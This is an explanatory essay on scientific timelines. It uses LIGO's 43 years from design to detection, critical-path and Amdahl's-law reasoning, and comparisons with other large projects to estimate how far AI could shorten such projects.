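# How long scientific advances take, with and without AI: LIGO and other cases

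## What a scientific timeline measures

Scientific advances can take days or decades. LIGO, the American observatory that first directly detected gravitational waves (ripples in space and time produced by accelerating masses), took 43 years to get from its founding design study in 1972 to its first signal in 2015. In September 2026, a system of AI agents at OpenAI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years.

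How much of LIGO's 43 years AI could have removed depends on what happened during those years and which steps had to wait for other steps.

### Where the clock starts and stops

LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, 99 years after Einstein predicted them in 1916 and 21 years after construction began at its two sites in 1994. Both figures are correct, but the 99 years include the wait for an instrument that could detect the waves, while the 21 years cover only building that instrument and getting it working.

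A timeline that starts in 1916 includes some forty years in which physicists had not agreed that gravitational waves existed. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott and colleagues, 2016), which announced the detection, gives 1916 as the year of the prediction but adds that physicists argued over whether the waves were real until a conference at Chapel Hill in 1957. According to the chronology in *When spacetime vibrates* (2025), Einstein corrected the formula in 1918, still missing a factor of 2, and in 1936 he and the physicist Rosen submitted a paper asserting that the waves could not occur.

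The year 1972 is a better starting point. Thorne and Weiss recall in *A Brief History of LIGO* that two physicists in Moscow outlined the method in 1962, proposing to use laser light to track the relative motion of freely hanging mirrors. In 1972, Weiss identified all the fundamental sources of noise that such a detector would face, found ways of dealing with each, and showed that the detector could in principle pick up waves from real astronomical sources. From then on, somebody knew how to build one, at least on paper. Weiss is not a neutral judge of his own study's importance, but the IEEE, an engineers' association, uses the same starting year in the text of its commemorative plaque, *Gravitational-Wave Antenna, 1972-1989*.

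With these dates and those in LIGO's *Timeline*, the count in years runs anywhere from 8 to 101:

| Start | First joint run, 2002 | First detection, 2015 | Nobel Prize, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's prediction, 1916 | 86 | 99 | 101 |
| End of the main debate about the waves' reality, 1957 | 45 | 58 | 60 |
| Method in outline, 1962 | 40 | 53 | 55 |
| Workable design, 1972 | 30 | 43 | 45 |
| First federal research money, 1979 | 23 | 36 | 38 |
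| Approval of construction, 1990 | 12 | 25 | 27 |
| Start of construction, 1994 | 8 | 21 | 23 |

Choosing a stopping point takes as much care. The first joint run produced data but detected no gravitational waves. In 2015 software flagged the signal within three minutes, but the paper came out almost five months later, on 11 February 2016. The Nobel Prize, a rough stand-in for acceptance, followed in 2017. A timeline that measured only how long it took to show that gravitational waves exist could end decades earlier, since, as Abbott and colleagues acknowledge, the energy loss of a pair of orbiting stars had already demonstrated it. Sources can also date the same technical milestone differently. LIGO's first detectors reached their design sensitivity (the weakest signal that the planners meant them to measure) in 2006 according to LIGO, and in 2010 according to Thorne and Weiss.

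Medical researchers have struggled with this for longer, because policy documents keep quoting 17 years as the time from research to treatment. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays. Three studies had arrived at 17 years, but by different routes. One added up other people's estimates for separate stages. Another traced citations back through four generations of papers on the care of newborns. In the third, on drugs from discovery to market, 17 years was the top of a range that began at 10, so the agreement among the three looks like coincidence.

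In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) followed seven treatments and health policies from discovery to British practice. They call the choice of starting point "to some extent arbitrary", and their figures suggest that the choice of endpoint matters just as much. For example, the first link between smoking and ill health came 26 years before a ban on television tobacco advertising and 54 years before a general ban.

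The time the AI proof took also depends on where the measurement starts and ends. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the proof took 88 hours from the launch of the first agents, and that a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17. But the problem's time-to-proof, the time from when a mathematical question is posed to when it is solved, is about 90 years. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* described mathematicians still working through the proof's 166 pages, so a timeline that ends when they have understood the argument was not yet complete.

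So the fair comparison with LIGO is 90 years against 99 for the open question, and 88 hours against 43 years for the attempt that succeeded. The difference between the two attempts remains enormous. It does flatter the machine a little, since the 88 hours leave out the training of the model and all the earlier mathematics that the agents could look up. (LIGO's 43 years leave out the invention of the laser, too.)

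### Steps that wait for each other

A total also doesn't show which steps overlapped. Hanney and colleagues ran into this with screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, dangerous swellings of the body's main artery. A community study started in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the next trial began in 1989, so they counted five years for that stage instead of seven. More people or machines can carry out parallel steps at the same time, but serial steps have to wait for each other.

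Two cooks can make a supper of soup and fresh bread in 165 minutes. One makes the bread, which needs 15 minutes of kneading, 90 of rising, 40 in the oven and 20 of cooling, in that order. Meanwhile, the other makes the soup, which needs 30 minutes of chopping and 90 of simmering. The bread is the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest possible duration of the whole. The rising is the bottleneck, the step that limits the overall pace, and adding more cooks would not shorten it.

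Suppose the second cook now has a machine that cuts the chopping from 30 minutes to 10. The speed-up factor (the time something takes without the help, divided by the time it takes with it) is 3 for the chopping but exactly 1 for the supper. A warm cupboard that halves the dough's rising time would help more. Even without the chopping machine, supper would be ready in 120 minutes, a speed-up factor of about 1.4. But the soup also takes 120 minutes, so speeding up the dough further would gain nothing unless the soup were faster too.

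Industrial planners put this into mathematics in the 1950s. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, drew a project as a network of arrows, one for each job, that meet at points they called events. An event cannot occur until the last of the jobs leading into it has finished:

$$t_0 = 0, \qquad t_j = \max_i \,(t_i + y_{ij})$$

Here $t_j$ is the earliest time at which event $j$ can occur, and $y_{ij}$ is the duration of the job that runs from event $i$ to event $j$. The value of $t$ for the last event is the shortest possible duration of the project. A job is critical if the time available for it equals the time it takes, so that any delay to it delays the whole project. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM* that they called the longest chain the "main chain"; the developers of a rival method came up with "critical path".

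The first real test was a $10 million chemical plant. Only about 10% of its jobs were critical. The calculation showed that hurrying only those jobs could save the builders two months at no extra cost, and two more for a 1% rise in direct costs. Only seven of the 156 deliveries were critical, and the company's regular schedulers had overlooked three of them.

Kelley and Walker treated waiting as a job, so a delivery or the authorization of funds gets an arrow and a duration in the project diagram like any other job. This detail is perhaps the most useful one for the history of science, because years of waiting for a government to pay for an observatory can lie on the critical path, just as pouring concrete can.

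### What a faster part does for the whole

The standard formula for this comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* against relying on many processors working in parallel. About 40% of executed instructions were housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential. He thought designers might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. However many processors worked on the rest, the whole could run only five to seven times faster.

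Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but the law that now bears Amdahl's name takes two lines to derive. Let the whole job take one unit of time. A share $p$ of that time gets faster by a factor $s$ and shrinks to $p/s$, while the remaining $1-p$ stays as it was. The overall speed-up factor $S$ is the old time divided by the new:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose AI makes 60% of a project ten times faster. The new duration is 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the old one, and $S$ is about 2.2. If the same 60% took no time at all, $S$ would still rise only to 2.5. For a project of 43 years that would mean about 20 years in the first case and 17 in the second. (The 60% is an illustration and not an estimate for LIGO.) Other values of $p$ and $s$ give these overall factors:

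| Share of the time that gets faster | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

AI could compress a decade of work into a year only by speeding up the steps that take up at least 90% of that decade, however capable it was.

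Real projects have more than two parts. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the general form, in which each part has its own share $w$ and its own speed-up $s$:

$$S = \frac{1}{w_1/s_1 + w_2/s_2 + \dots}$$

If the thinking in a project takes 40% of the time and goes ten times faster, the building takes another 40% and goes 1.25 times faster, and the waiting takes 20% and stays the same, the whole project goes 1/(0.04 + 0.32 + 0.20), or about 1.8, times faster. A part can also slow down, giving it an $s$ below 1, for instance if people spend longer checking work AI produced.

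$p$ is easy to get wrong because it is the share of elapsed time on the critical path, which may have little to do with the share of effort. A hundred people writing software while the mirrors are on order may do most of the work and cause none of the delay. Amdahl's law also assumes that the parts of a project follow one another. If some run in parallel, the law gives only an upper limit on the overall speedup. In the supper example, rising takes 55% of the 165 minutes, so making the dough rise ten times faster should speed up the whole meal by a factor of about 2.0. The actual factor is 1.4, because the soup is not ready by then.

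Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, raised a different objection, that people rarely use a bigger machine to finish the same job sooner. They enlarge the job to fill the time they have, and most of the growth is in the parallel part. This is why three programs with a serial share of 0.4 to 0.8% achieved speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. For a job of fixed size, Amdahl's formula would have allowed roughly 110 to 200.

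How much Gustafson's argument matters for science depends on the goal. The first detection of a gravitational wave is close to a job of fixed size, so the argument gives no reason to expect it any sooner. Gustafson's description fits better when a science can always use another simulation or a finer survey.

### A task, a project, a field

"AI speeds up science" can mean that a physicist writes an analysis program in an hour instead of a day, that a detection comes years sooner, or that a whole field produces more results per year. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

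The critical path and Amdahl's law limit how much speeding up one task can shorten a whole project. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) gives the example of an AI that designs a perfect drug in seconds, though the clinical trials still take years. Liang also applies Amdahl's law to the thinking itself, arguing that a person has to make the decisions that are too new for the AI to predict, and that these stay serial however many agents handle the rest. The assumption that a person must decide is weakest where a computer can check the answer, as Liang partly grants. In the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and passed useful ideas from one group to another, but the agents found the proof.

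A field can also produce results faster without its projects getting shorter. Suppose ten research groups each take ten years to complete a project, and one group finishes each year. If AI takes over enough routine work for the same people to run twenty projects at once, the field gets two results a year, but each project still takes ten years. Faster work within projects can also fail to increase a field's output. If every group needs the same telescope and it has no free nights, groups that prepare faster only wait longer to use it. A rise in the number of papers is therefore poor evidence that the next LIGO will take less than 43 years.

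Several kinds of evidence help show how much of a gain at one level carries over to the next. Case histories show how the years leading to a single advance were spent, but historians mostly write them about successes. Statistics on many projects are less selective but also less detailed. Models of research produce estimates from assumptions about bottlenecks, and the estimates are only as good as those assumptions. Arguments about reasoning and experiment concern how much laboratory work a better thinker could skip. Results from AI systems already used in mathematics and on real instruments are the most direct evidence, provided one checks whether they concern a task, a project or a field. Forecasts cover years for which there is no data yet.

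## LIGO from the first design to the first detection

Researchers spent most of the 43 years between LIGO's first design and its first detection making a single, difficult measurement possible.

### How the detector works

A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it at right angles to that direction, and then does the reverse. Physicists express its strength as a strain, the change in a length divided by that length. LIGO measures strain with an interferometer, an instrument that splits a light beam, sends the parts along separate paths and compares them when they return. At each of LIGO's two sites, a laser shines on a partly transparent mirror, which sends half the light down each of two 4 km arms at right angles to each other. Mirrors at the far ends send the light back. When the arms are the same length, the returning beams cancel each other at the exit, and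 a light sensor there records almost nothing. A passing wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, so the beams no longer cancel and light reaches the sensor.

The waves that astronomers could reasonably hope for have a strain of about 10⁻²¹ at most. Over an arm of length $L$, a strain $h$ changes the length by

$$\Delta L = hL \approx 10^{-21} \times 4{,}000\ \text{m} = 4 \times 10^{-18}\ \text{m}$$

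*GW150914* (Abbott 2016), which describes the detectors behind the discovery, reports that the first signal changed their arm length by about one 200th of the radius of a proton.

Weiss (2017), in *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, I*, divides the difficulty into two factors of a trillion. The wavelength of the laser light is about 10⁻⁶ m, so the instrument has to measure roughly a trillionth of a wavelength. Even in quiet places the ground also moves by about 10⁻⁶ m, so the mirrors need isolating from it by another factor of a trillion. (Much of that movement is slower than the waves LIGO looks for. Above 10 vibrations a second, or 10 Hz, Abbott puts the necessary reduction at about ten billion.)

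Longer arms would make the change in length easier to measure, and the best length for a 100 Hz wave would be 750 km. LIGO makes up for some of the missing length with an extra mirror near the start of each arm, which keeps the light bouncing back and forth about 300 times. But bouncing also multiplies the effect of any random movement of the mirrors, so it cannot replace real length. The experiment therefore could not stay in a university laboratory and needed government funding.

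### Nine kinds of noise

In *Electromagnetically Coupled Broadband Gravitational Antenna* (1972), Weiss used published measurements and textbook physics to estimate nine disturbances that could move the mirrors or imitate their movement.

With the mirrors fixed to the ground, seismic noise would have swamped the signal. Weiss proposed hanging them as pendulums. If you hold a weight on a string and move your hand slowly, the weight follows, but if you shake your hand quickly, it hardly moves. For a pendulum that swings at frequency $f_0$, the share of a faster vibration $f$ that reaches the mirror is about

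$$\frac{x_{\text{mirror}}}{x_{\text{ground}}} \approx \left(\frac{f_0}{f}\right)^2$$

A pendulum that swings once a second passes on a hundredth of a vibration at 10 Hz. Hanging one pendulum below another multiplies the effect, so four of them pass on a hundred-millionth. Weiss warned that each added moving part would also give unwanted motions new ways to affect one another. Advanced LIGO, the second generation of detectors, which made the discovery, uses four pendulums in series for each mirror. They hang from a platform that senses the ground's movement and cancels it, much as noise-cancelling headphones do with sound. By Abbott's figures, the pendulums reduce the shaking by a factor of ten million and the platform by another factor of a thousand. Barry Barish, LIGO's director from 1994, told Hesla, a writer for *Symmetry* magazine, that the idea of such active isolation was about 15 years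 old, but the technology did not exist and took years to develop.

Heat is harder to keep out, because it makes the atoms of the mirrors and their suspensions jiggle. Weiss's remedy was to use materials that ring for a long time when struck. These concentrate the jiggling around a few frequencies, which a designer can place outside the range the detector is meant to measure. Initial LIGO, the first generation, hung its mirrors on steel wire. Advanced LIGO hangs them on fibers of fused silica, a very pure glass, developed by groups in Moscow and Glasgow.

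Three of the nine noise sources come from the laser. Light arrives as separate photons, at slightly irregular intervals, and the irregularity looks like movement of the mirrors. Weiss expected this photon noise to be the largest. It falls with the square root of the light's power, so a hundred times more power makes it ten times smaller. In its first run, Advanced LIGO sent only 20 watts into the interferometer but built up nearly 100 kilowatts in the arms by trapping and reusing the light.

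More light also pushes harder on the mirrors, and the push fluctuates. With Weiss's half-watt laser, these fluctuations were negligible, about a millionth of the thermal noise by power. They are no longer negligible at 100 kilowatts, which is one reason the mirrors grew from 11 kg to 40 kg. Small drifts in the laser's frequency matter when the two arms differ in length, so Weiss kept the arms equal. The German physicists who later built prototypes found that stray light made the drifts a problem anyway, so they had to stabilize the laser.

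The remaining four looked small in the calculations. Gas molecules left in the chamber push unevenly on a mirror that the laser has warmed, so the chamber needs a good vacuum. In the 1989 plans, the more important reason for the vacuum is that gas scatters the light along the arms. Cosmic-ray particles move a mirror by about 10⁻²⁰ m once a second, and Weiss suggested going underground if this mattered. LIGO was built on the surface and has a cosmic-ray detector running as a check. The mirrors also need shielding from electric and magnetic fields. They can't be shielded from gravity, and pressure waves passing through the air and ground change the gravitational pull on them. Weiss calculated that this effect was tiny at most frequencies, but below a few hertz it still severely limits detectors on Earth.

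Weiss's estimate of photon noise corresponds to mirror movements of a few times 10⁻¹⁸ m over a band 100 Hz wide, roughly the size of the 2015 signal. The estimate applies only above about 200 Hz, because thermal noise dominated the 1972 design at lower frequencies. Still, it means that 43 years before the detection, one physicist with existing data could do most of the calculations it required, but not all of them. Weiss concedes in the Nobel lecture that the German group, working on a 3-meter instrument, established some fundamental noise sources that the study had neglected.

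### Five stages

The 43 years divide into five stages:

| Stage | Years | Length in years | What people were waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and prototypes, up to the construction proposal | 1972–1989 | 17 | Inventions, and money to test them |
| Approval, choice of sites, change of leadership | 1989–1994 | 5 | Decisions in Washington and at Caltech |
| Construction | 1994–1999 | 5 | Concrete, steel and vacuum pipes |
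| Commissioning, and searches that found nothing | 1999–2010 | 11 | Noise hunting, then nature; meanwhile, technology for the next detector |
| Installing and tuning Advanced LIGO, up to the detection | 2010–2015 | 5 | Installation and more noise hunting, and for a few days nature |

In practice, the stages overlapped. For example, technicians were installing the first detectors before the buildings were finished, and development of Advanced LIGO continued through most of the fourth stage.

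### Seventeen years of prototypes

Weiss's study was partly a response to the physicist Joseph Weber's mistaken announcement in 1969 that gravitational waves were making large aluminum bars ring. Whitcomb (2016), in *Historical Context for LIGO’s Detection of Gravitational Waves*, counts at least 19 bar detectors that physicists in eight countries built over the next two decades. None confirmed the claim. Weber had brought many people into the field, but the failure to confirm his result made reviewers pessimistic about it.

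Weiss asked to build a 1.5-meter prototype at MIT with military research money. The support ended in 1974, when opponents and some supporters of the Vietnam War were pressing the armed forces to fund only research that served the military's mission. Weiss then spent several years applying to other agencies, whose reviewers doubted that the method could work. Meanwhile, the German group at Garching built its 3-meter interferometer and then a 30-meter one to test whether the noise changed with size as expected. It did, and Weiss says the results helped make the case for LIGO. In Glasgow, Ronald Drever's group used resonating arms, as LIGO does today, instead of Weiss's scheme for bouncing the light.

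Kip Thorne, a theorist at Caltech, also doubted at first that anyone would reach the necessary sensitivity in his lifetime, according to a quote in The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Conversations with Weiss and with Vladimir Braginsky in Moscow changed his mind, and Caltech hired Drever to start an experimental group. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the American agency for basic research, began paying for the work in 1979. By then Weiss had gone about five years without proper funding. The field lost less time than that because the German and Scottish groups were solving the same problems in the meantime.

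By 1983, Weiss and several colleagues had worked with industrial engineers on a study of a detector several kilometers long. The largest prototypes measured 30 and 40 meters. Drever wanted to build a detector of intermediate length first, but according to the summary of Caltech Archives' *Ronald W. P. Drever Oral History Interview*, Thorne said that nobody would fund it. Whitcomb, who helped lead the Caltech group from 1980, lists the objections to a detector of, say, 400 meters: it would be expensive, find little of scientific interest, and prolong the project so much that good people would stay away. So LIGO went straight from 40 meters to 4 km, a hundredfold increase in length that required at least a hundredfold improvement in performance.

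### Why there were two generations

The construction proposal of December 1989 dealt with the risk by planning two generations of detectors for the same buildings. Initial LIGO would rely as far as possible on techniques that the laboratories had already demonstrated, and Advanced LIGO would later use techniques that were still under development. *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, II* (Barish, 2017) describes detection as "possible" with the first and "probable" with the second. The best theoretical estimates at the time suggested that a detection would take much better sensitivity than Initial LIGO's, so the first detectors would probably find nothing. The planners were nevertheless asking for the largest sum the NSF had ever spent on a project.

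Thorne and Weiss maintain that the leap from the prototypes to the advanced detectors was too great to make in one step, and the dates of the inventions support them. A LIGO chronology dates the idea of multiple pendulums to 1984, but the first demonstration of active isolation to 1998, the glass suspension to 2000 and the full laser power to 2005. A team that insisted on building only the advanced version would have had nothing to install for years and no experience of holding mirrors steady 4 km apart.

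Nobody can rerun the project to test this, and Thorne and Weiss are defending a plan they helped to write. Still, the second generation started up so much faster than the first that the practice must have helped. The plan was also cheaper than it sounds. According to Whitcomb, the buildings and the vacuum system made up about 80% of the initial construction cost, and the engineers designed both to serve the later detectors without major changes. Separating the facilities from the detectors also let construction start before anyone had finished designing the instruments.

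### Congress and the management crisis

The NSF's governing board approved construction in May 1990, but both chambers of Congress removed the construction money that year and left $500,000 for research, according to the American Institute of Physics's retrospective *LIGO* (1999). In 1991, The Scientist reported that the astrophysicist Tony Tyson had told a House committee that LIGO would not be sensitive enough to measure gravitational waves and that small projects would make better use of the money. House members voted against construction, but the Senate supported it, and in September the two chambers agreed on the full $23.5 million that the government had requested.

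Tyson was right about Initial LIGO. The case for building it depended on a second generation of detectors that nobody could yet describe in detail.

The choice of sites in Washington State and Louisiana in 1992 won the project supporters in Congress. By then its management was failing. In 1986 an NSF panel had insisted that a single director replace the joint leadership of Drever, Weiss and Thorne, and in 1987 Caltech appointed the physicist Rochus Vogt. Vogt and Drever fell out. *Researchers Make Waves on Gravity Study Effort* (Los Angeles Times, April 1993) reported, citing people familiar with the project, that Vogt had at one point locked Drever out of the office and cut off his access to computers. The feud reflected a reasonable disagreement about whether to keep to the schedule or do more research first. The NSF official in charge told the newspaper that LIGO was back on track.

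Barish gave a much harsher account in a 1998 interview for the Caltech Archives. LIGO had failed a technical review in 1992 and a management review in 1993, Barish recalled, both worse than any Barish had ever seen. Barish said nothing had happened since the 1989 proposal. The design still called for a gas laser, while the rival projects in Europe and Japan had moved on to solid-state lasers, and the electronics belonged to the 1970s or 1980s. Barish also said the NSF had not released any money for construction. A new director has an obvious interest in making the inherited project look bad, but the withheld money is on record. In July 1994, a Senate subcommittee barred any spending from the next year's budget until the board had approved a new management plan, according to AIP's *Good News for NSF’s Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory* (1994), and by November the NSF was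 waiting to release $85 million.

Vogt was dismissed after an NSF meeting in January 1994, according to the summary of Caltech Archives' *Thomas A. Tombrello Oral History Interview on LIGO*. Barish asked for a month to decide whether to take over, then accepted without being convinced that LIGO could succeed. He told the interviewer that he decided to accept because he had failed to prove that LIGO could not succeed.

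Some of the changes that followed were in staffing. Congress had just cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, and Barish hired some of its best staff, including Gary Sanders as project manager. Some existing LIGO staff had to leave, and in CERN Courier's *Success in scientific management* (2020), Barish describes the first task as making LIGO smaller. But he told the Caltech interviewer that the worst mistake had been keeping some destructive people for too long. He had little choice at first, because much of the technical knowledge existed only in their heads and filing cabinets.

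Barish switched to solid-state lasers, which required new mirrors because mirrors are coated for one wavelength. Computers replaced the old electronics wherever that was still possible. In 1997, Barish set up the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, which let outside scientists work on the data and on future detectors on equal terms with those at Caltech and MIT.

All this raised the price. The board had approved $212 million for construction and related research, and in November 1994 it added $84.7 million, for a total of almost $300 million. It also approved $68.7 million for commissioning and operations up to 2001. According to AIP, the largest part of the construction increase, $36.6 million, came from extending the schedule from four years to seven. More staff cost $16 million. A late project has to pay its staff for longer, so delay makes it more expensive and easier to cancel. Inside Science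 cites a congressional analysis of 30 large federal science projects that traced many of the cost overruns to earlier underfunding by Congress.

It is hard to say whether the crisis delayed the first detection by the full five years. Solid-state lasers were new in 1994, so a detector built promptly in 1990 would have used older technology. Initial LIGO detected nothing, so the crisis delayed the first detection only if it delayed Advanced LIGO, which depended on inventions as well as buildings. But Barish thought the standstill would keep causing delays after 1994. Engineers had to fit digital controls into a design that had not allowed for them, and Barish called the result a patchwork.

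### Construction and noise hunting

Construction went smoothly. Crews broke ground in Washington State in July 1994 and built 4-km steel tubes, 1.2 meters wide, that hold one of the largest high vacuums in the world. Spending peaked at $80 million a year. Barish ran construction like a bridge project, with a strict hierarchy, budgets and delivery dates. At the inauguration in November 1999, the NSF's director praised LIGO for being on time and on budget, which was true relative to the 1994 plan.

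The next stage was commissioning, in which a team makes a newly built machine work and removes its faults and noise. Barish had promised the NSF that LIGO would perform as designed in 2002, two and a half years after construction ended, but he privately doubted that this was enough time.

To explain the doubt, Barish compared LIGO to an old cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, that only one operator could tune. Turning one knob upset the setting of another, and this operator knew from experience how to compensate. LIGO had 15 or 20 such knobs. Correcting the tilt of one mirror changed its distance from the next, and the correcting magnets and circuits added noise of their own. Engineers could calculate some of these interactions beforehand, but not all of them. They had to learn the rest from the machine, and the machine did not exist until 1999. (Advanced LIGO has more than 300 digital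 control loops.)

In October 2000, the team first got one of the interferometers to "lock", meaning that every mirror was held in position so that the light resonated. The first joint run followed in August 2002. The lowest strain noise was then 10⁻¹⁹, almost 700 times the 1.5 × 10⁻²² that Thorne and Weiss give as design sensitivity. Over the following years, the team alternated between taking data and tracking down the noise it revealed. They completed six runs in all and detected no gravitational waves.

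LIGO probably first reached design sensitivity in March 2005, the date in its detailed chronology, rather than in 2006 or 2010. Its fifth run, from November 2005 to October 2007, collected a full year of data at that level. The 2006 date in LIGO's shorter timeline probably reflects this run, which continued throughout that year. Thorne and Weiss give 2010 as the end of a series of improving searches, and probably mean the level the detectors had reached by then. Barish's private doubt was justified, since the target slipped by about three years.

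For the five years after 2005, initial LIGO worked as intended, but its operators could only hope that a violent cosmic event would happen close enough to detect.

### Advanced LIGO

Work on the next generation, Advanced LIGO, had been going on in parallel since about 2000. Sources also disagree about when it was approved. Barish says in one place that the NSF approved it in 2003, and in another that the technology was ready to propose by about 2004. According to the chronology, LIGO submitted the proposal in 2003, the board approved it in October 2004, and the funded project began in April 2008. These dates fit the other accounts, except for Barish's approval date of 2003, which is the year of the proposal.

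The three and a half years between approval and funding were probably not a complete loss. LIGO had only one set of tunnels, and for two of those years the detectors in them were running the long search that everybody wanted to finish. The project started six months after that search ended. Starting earlier would have shortened the 43 years only if the scientists had been willing to cut the search short, or had built components sooner and stored them.

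Installation began in 2010, after the sixth run. The Louisiana detector was complete in April 2014 and locked for two hours in May. By July, within three months of that lock, it was more sensitive than Initial LIGO had ever been. Initial LIGO had taken about four and a half years to get from its first lock to its design sensitivity. Better hardware must explain part of the difference, but the difference is also the strongest evidence that people had learned from the first generation how to get the second working. The detector in Washington State caught up early in 2015. By September, the lowest noise was 7 × 10⁻²³, still about three times the new design's target.

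### How sensitivity shortens the wait

Going from 1.5 × 10⁻²² to 7 × 10⁻²³ sounds like a modest return on five years of work. It was enough because of geometry. LIGO measures the amplitude of a wave, which falls in proportion to distance, so halving the noise doubles the distance at which the same collision is detectable. Doubling the distance multiplies the volume of space by eight. If collisions are spread evenly through space, the expected number of detections $N$ is

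$$N = R \times \tfrac{4}{3}\pi d^3 \times t$$

where $R$ is the number of collisions per unit of volume per year, $d$ is the reach of the detector and $t$ is the observing time. Setting $N$ to 1 gives the average wait for a detection, which shrinks with the cube of the reach.

Suppose a detector's operators can expect one event in ten years. If they switch it off for a year to double its reach, they can then expect an event every 15 months. Barish gives this as the reason LIGO spends a good part of its time on improvements instead of very long runs. With ten times the reach, one day of observation is equivalent to 1,000 days, or nearly three years, with the old detector.

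The actual gain in 2015 varied with frequency. Abbott reports noise three to four times lower than in the last Initial LIGO run between 100 and 300 Hz, so the detectors could search 27 to 64 times the volume. At 50 Hz, where the new isolation and suspensions made the most difference, the noise was almost 100 times lower. Barish cubed that hundredfold gain for Hesla and got an event rate a million times higher, an overestimate because a signal from colliding black holes rises through the whole frequency range and gets the full gain only at the low end. Still, the new detectors covered more volume multiplied by time in their first 16 days of joint data than all the earlier runs combined.

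The signal arrived on 14 September 2015, before the first official search had begun. It came from two black holes, about 36 and 29 times as massive as the Sun, that had merged some 1.3 billion light years away. The last version of Initial LIGO would not have detected it.

The date of the first detection also depended on luck. Astronomers could estimate how often pairs of neutron stars collide, because radio telescopes had found such pairs in our own galaxy, and many people expected these collisions to be LIGO's first source. They had no definite prediction for black holes. If pairs of black holes had been very rare, the first detection would probably have been the neutron-star collision of August 2017, and LIGO would have taken 45 years.

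Barish heard about the signal at breakfast and did not believe it was real for about two months. The first month went into making sure that nobody had planted it in the data, and the second into checking that the detectors, which had been running for only a few days when it appeared, could not have produced it themselves in some unfamiliar way.

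## Other large projects, slow and fast

LIGO needed inventions, government money, large buildings and years of tuning, and its history alone can't show how much each of them mattered. Other projects come closer to separating them. India, for example, is building a detector that other people have already invented, while the engineers of the James Webb Space Telescope had to finish an instrument that nobody could repair afterwards. The starting points are as debatable as LIGO's, and the costs are mostly in the prices of the time:

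| Project | From | To | Years | Cost | What took longest or did most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIGO-India | Proposal, 2011 | First observations, planned for 2030 | 19 | About $320 million | Approvals, land and contracts |
| Superconducting Super Collider | President's backing, 1987 | Cancellation, 1993 | 6 | Over $2 billion spent, of more than $11 billion | Rising costs and yearly votes |
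| Large Hadron Collider | First workshop, 1984 | Higgs boson, 2012 | 28 | Almost $10 billion | Approval, then magnets |
| James Webb Space Telescope | First workshop, 1989 | Launch, 2021 | 32 | $9.7 billion | Assembly and testing |
| ITER | Summit agreement, 1985 | First research, planned for 2034 | 49 | Over €20 billion | New kinds of parts from many countries |
| Manhattan Project | Army takes over, 1942 | First test, 1945 | 3 | About $2 billion | Making uranium and plutonium |
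| Human Genome Project | Launch, 1990 | Completion, 2003 | 13 | $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | Making sequencing cheap enough |

### A copy of LIGO

The planners of Advanced LIGO meant to put two of their three detectors at the same site in Washington State. A detector on another continent would make it much easier to tell where in the sky a signal came from, so they offered one to Australia, which could not find the money in time, and then to India. Under the arrangement described in *IndIGO and LIGO-India* (Unnikrishnan, 2015), the Americans supply the design, lasers, mirrors and the systems that isolate them from vibration, while India supplies the site, buildings, vacuum tubes and the people to install and run everything. Unnikrishnan, one of the Indian physicists behind the plan, thought this would save perhaps eight to ten years.

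When construction began, Rana Adhikari of Caltech said the project had been "20 years in the making", according to Neith (2026), in *LIGO-India Breaks Ground on New Observatory*. The formal steps account for most of that time:

| Step | Date | Time since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed proposal to the Indian government | November 2011 | |
| Approval in principle | February 2016 | 4 years 3 months |
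| Approval of construction money | April 2023 | 7 years 2 months |
| Call for construction bids | April 2025 | 2 years |
| Contract | February 2026 | 10 months |
| Ground-breaking | April 2026 | 2 months |
| First observations (target) | 2030 | About 4 years |

The American side decided quickly. The NSF's governing board authorized the transfer in August 2012, nine months after the proposal, according to *LIGO-India*, a page by IndIGO, the consortium that proposed the project. India's cabinet took another three and a half years to approve the project in principle, and did so six days after LIGO announced the first detection. The announcement probably helped. But The Hindu's *Union Cabinet clears LIGO-India gravitational wave observatory* reported that a final decision on funding was still some time away.

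The project made some progress in the seven years that followed. According to *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021), surveyors examined 22 possible sites, and the project finished acquiring the land in 2019. *India Approves Construction of Its Own LIGO* (Clavin, 2023) adds that by the time the money came through, the partners had designed the buildings, built access roads, and made and tested vacuum chambers. Progress after 2023 is harder to find. The Indian Express' *Nearly a year after tender, Rs 1,600-crore gravitational wave observatory in limbo* (2026) found that officials had repeatedly extended the deadline for bids, and that in February 2026 the only building on the site was an office. A senior official told the newspaper that this was the right pace for a project India had never attempted before.

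Meanwhile, the parts that had taken decades to invent were in storage in the United States. NSF's *Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO)* puts their value at about $80 million and mentions an outside review of how to store them long term.

About three quarters of the time from the proposal to the planned first observations had passed before construction began. Even if the Indian team could build, install and tune the detector instantly, the whole project would be only about 1.3 times as fast.

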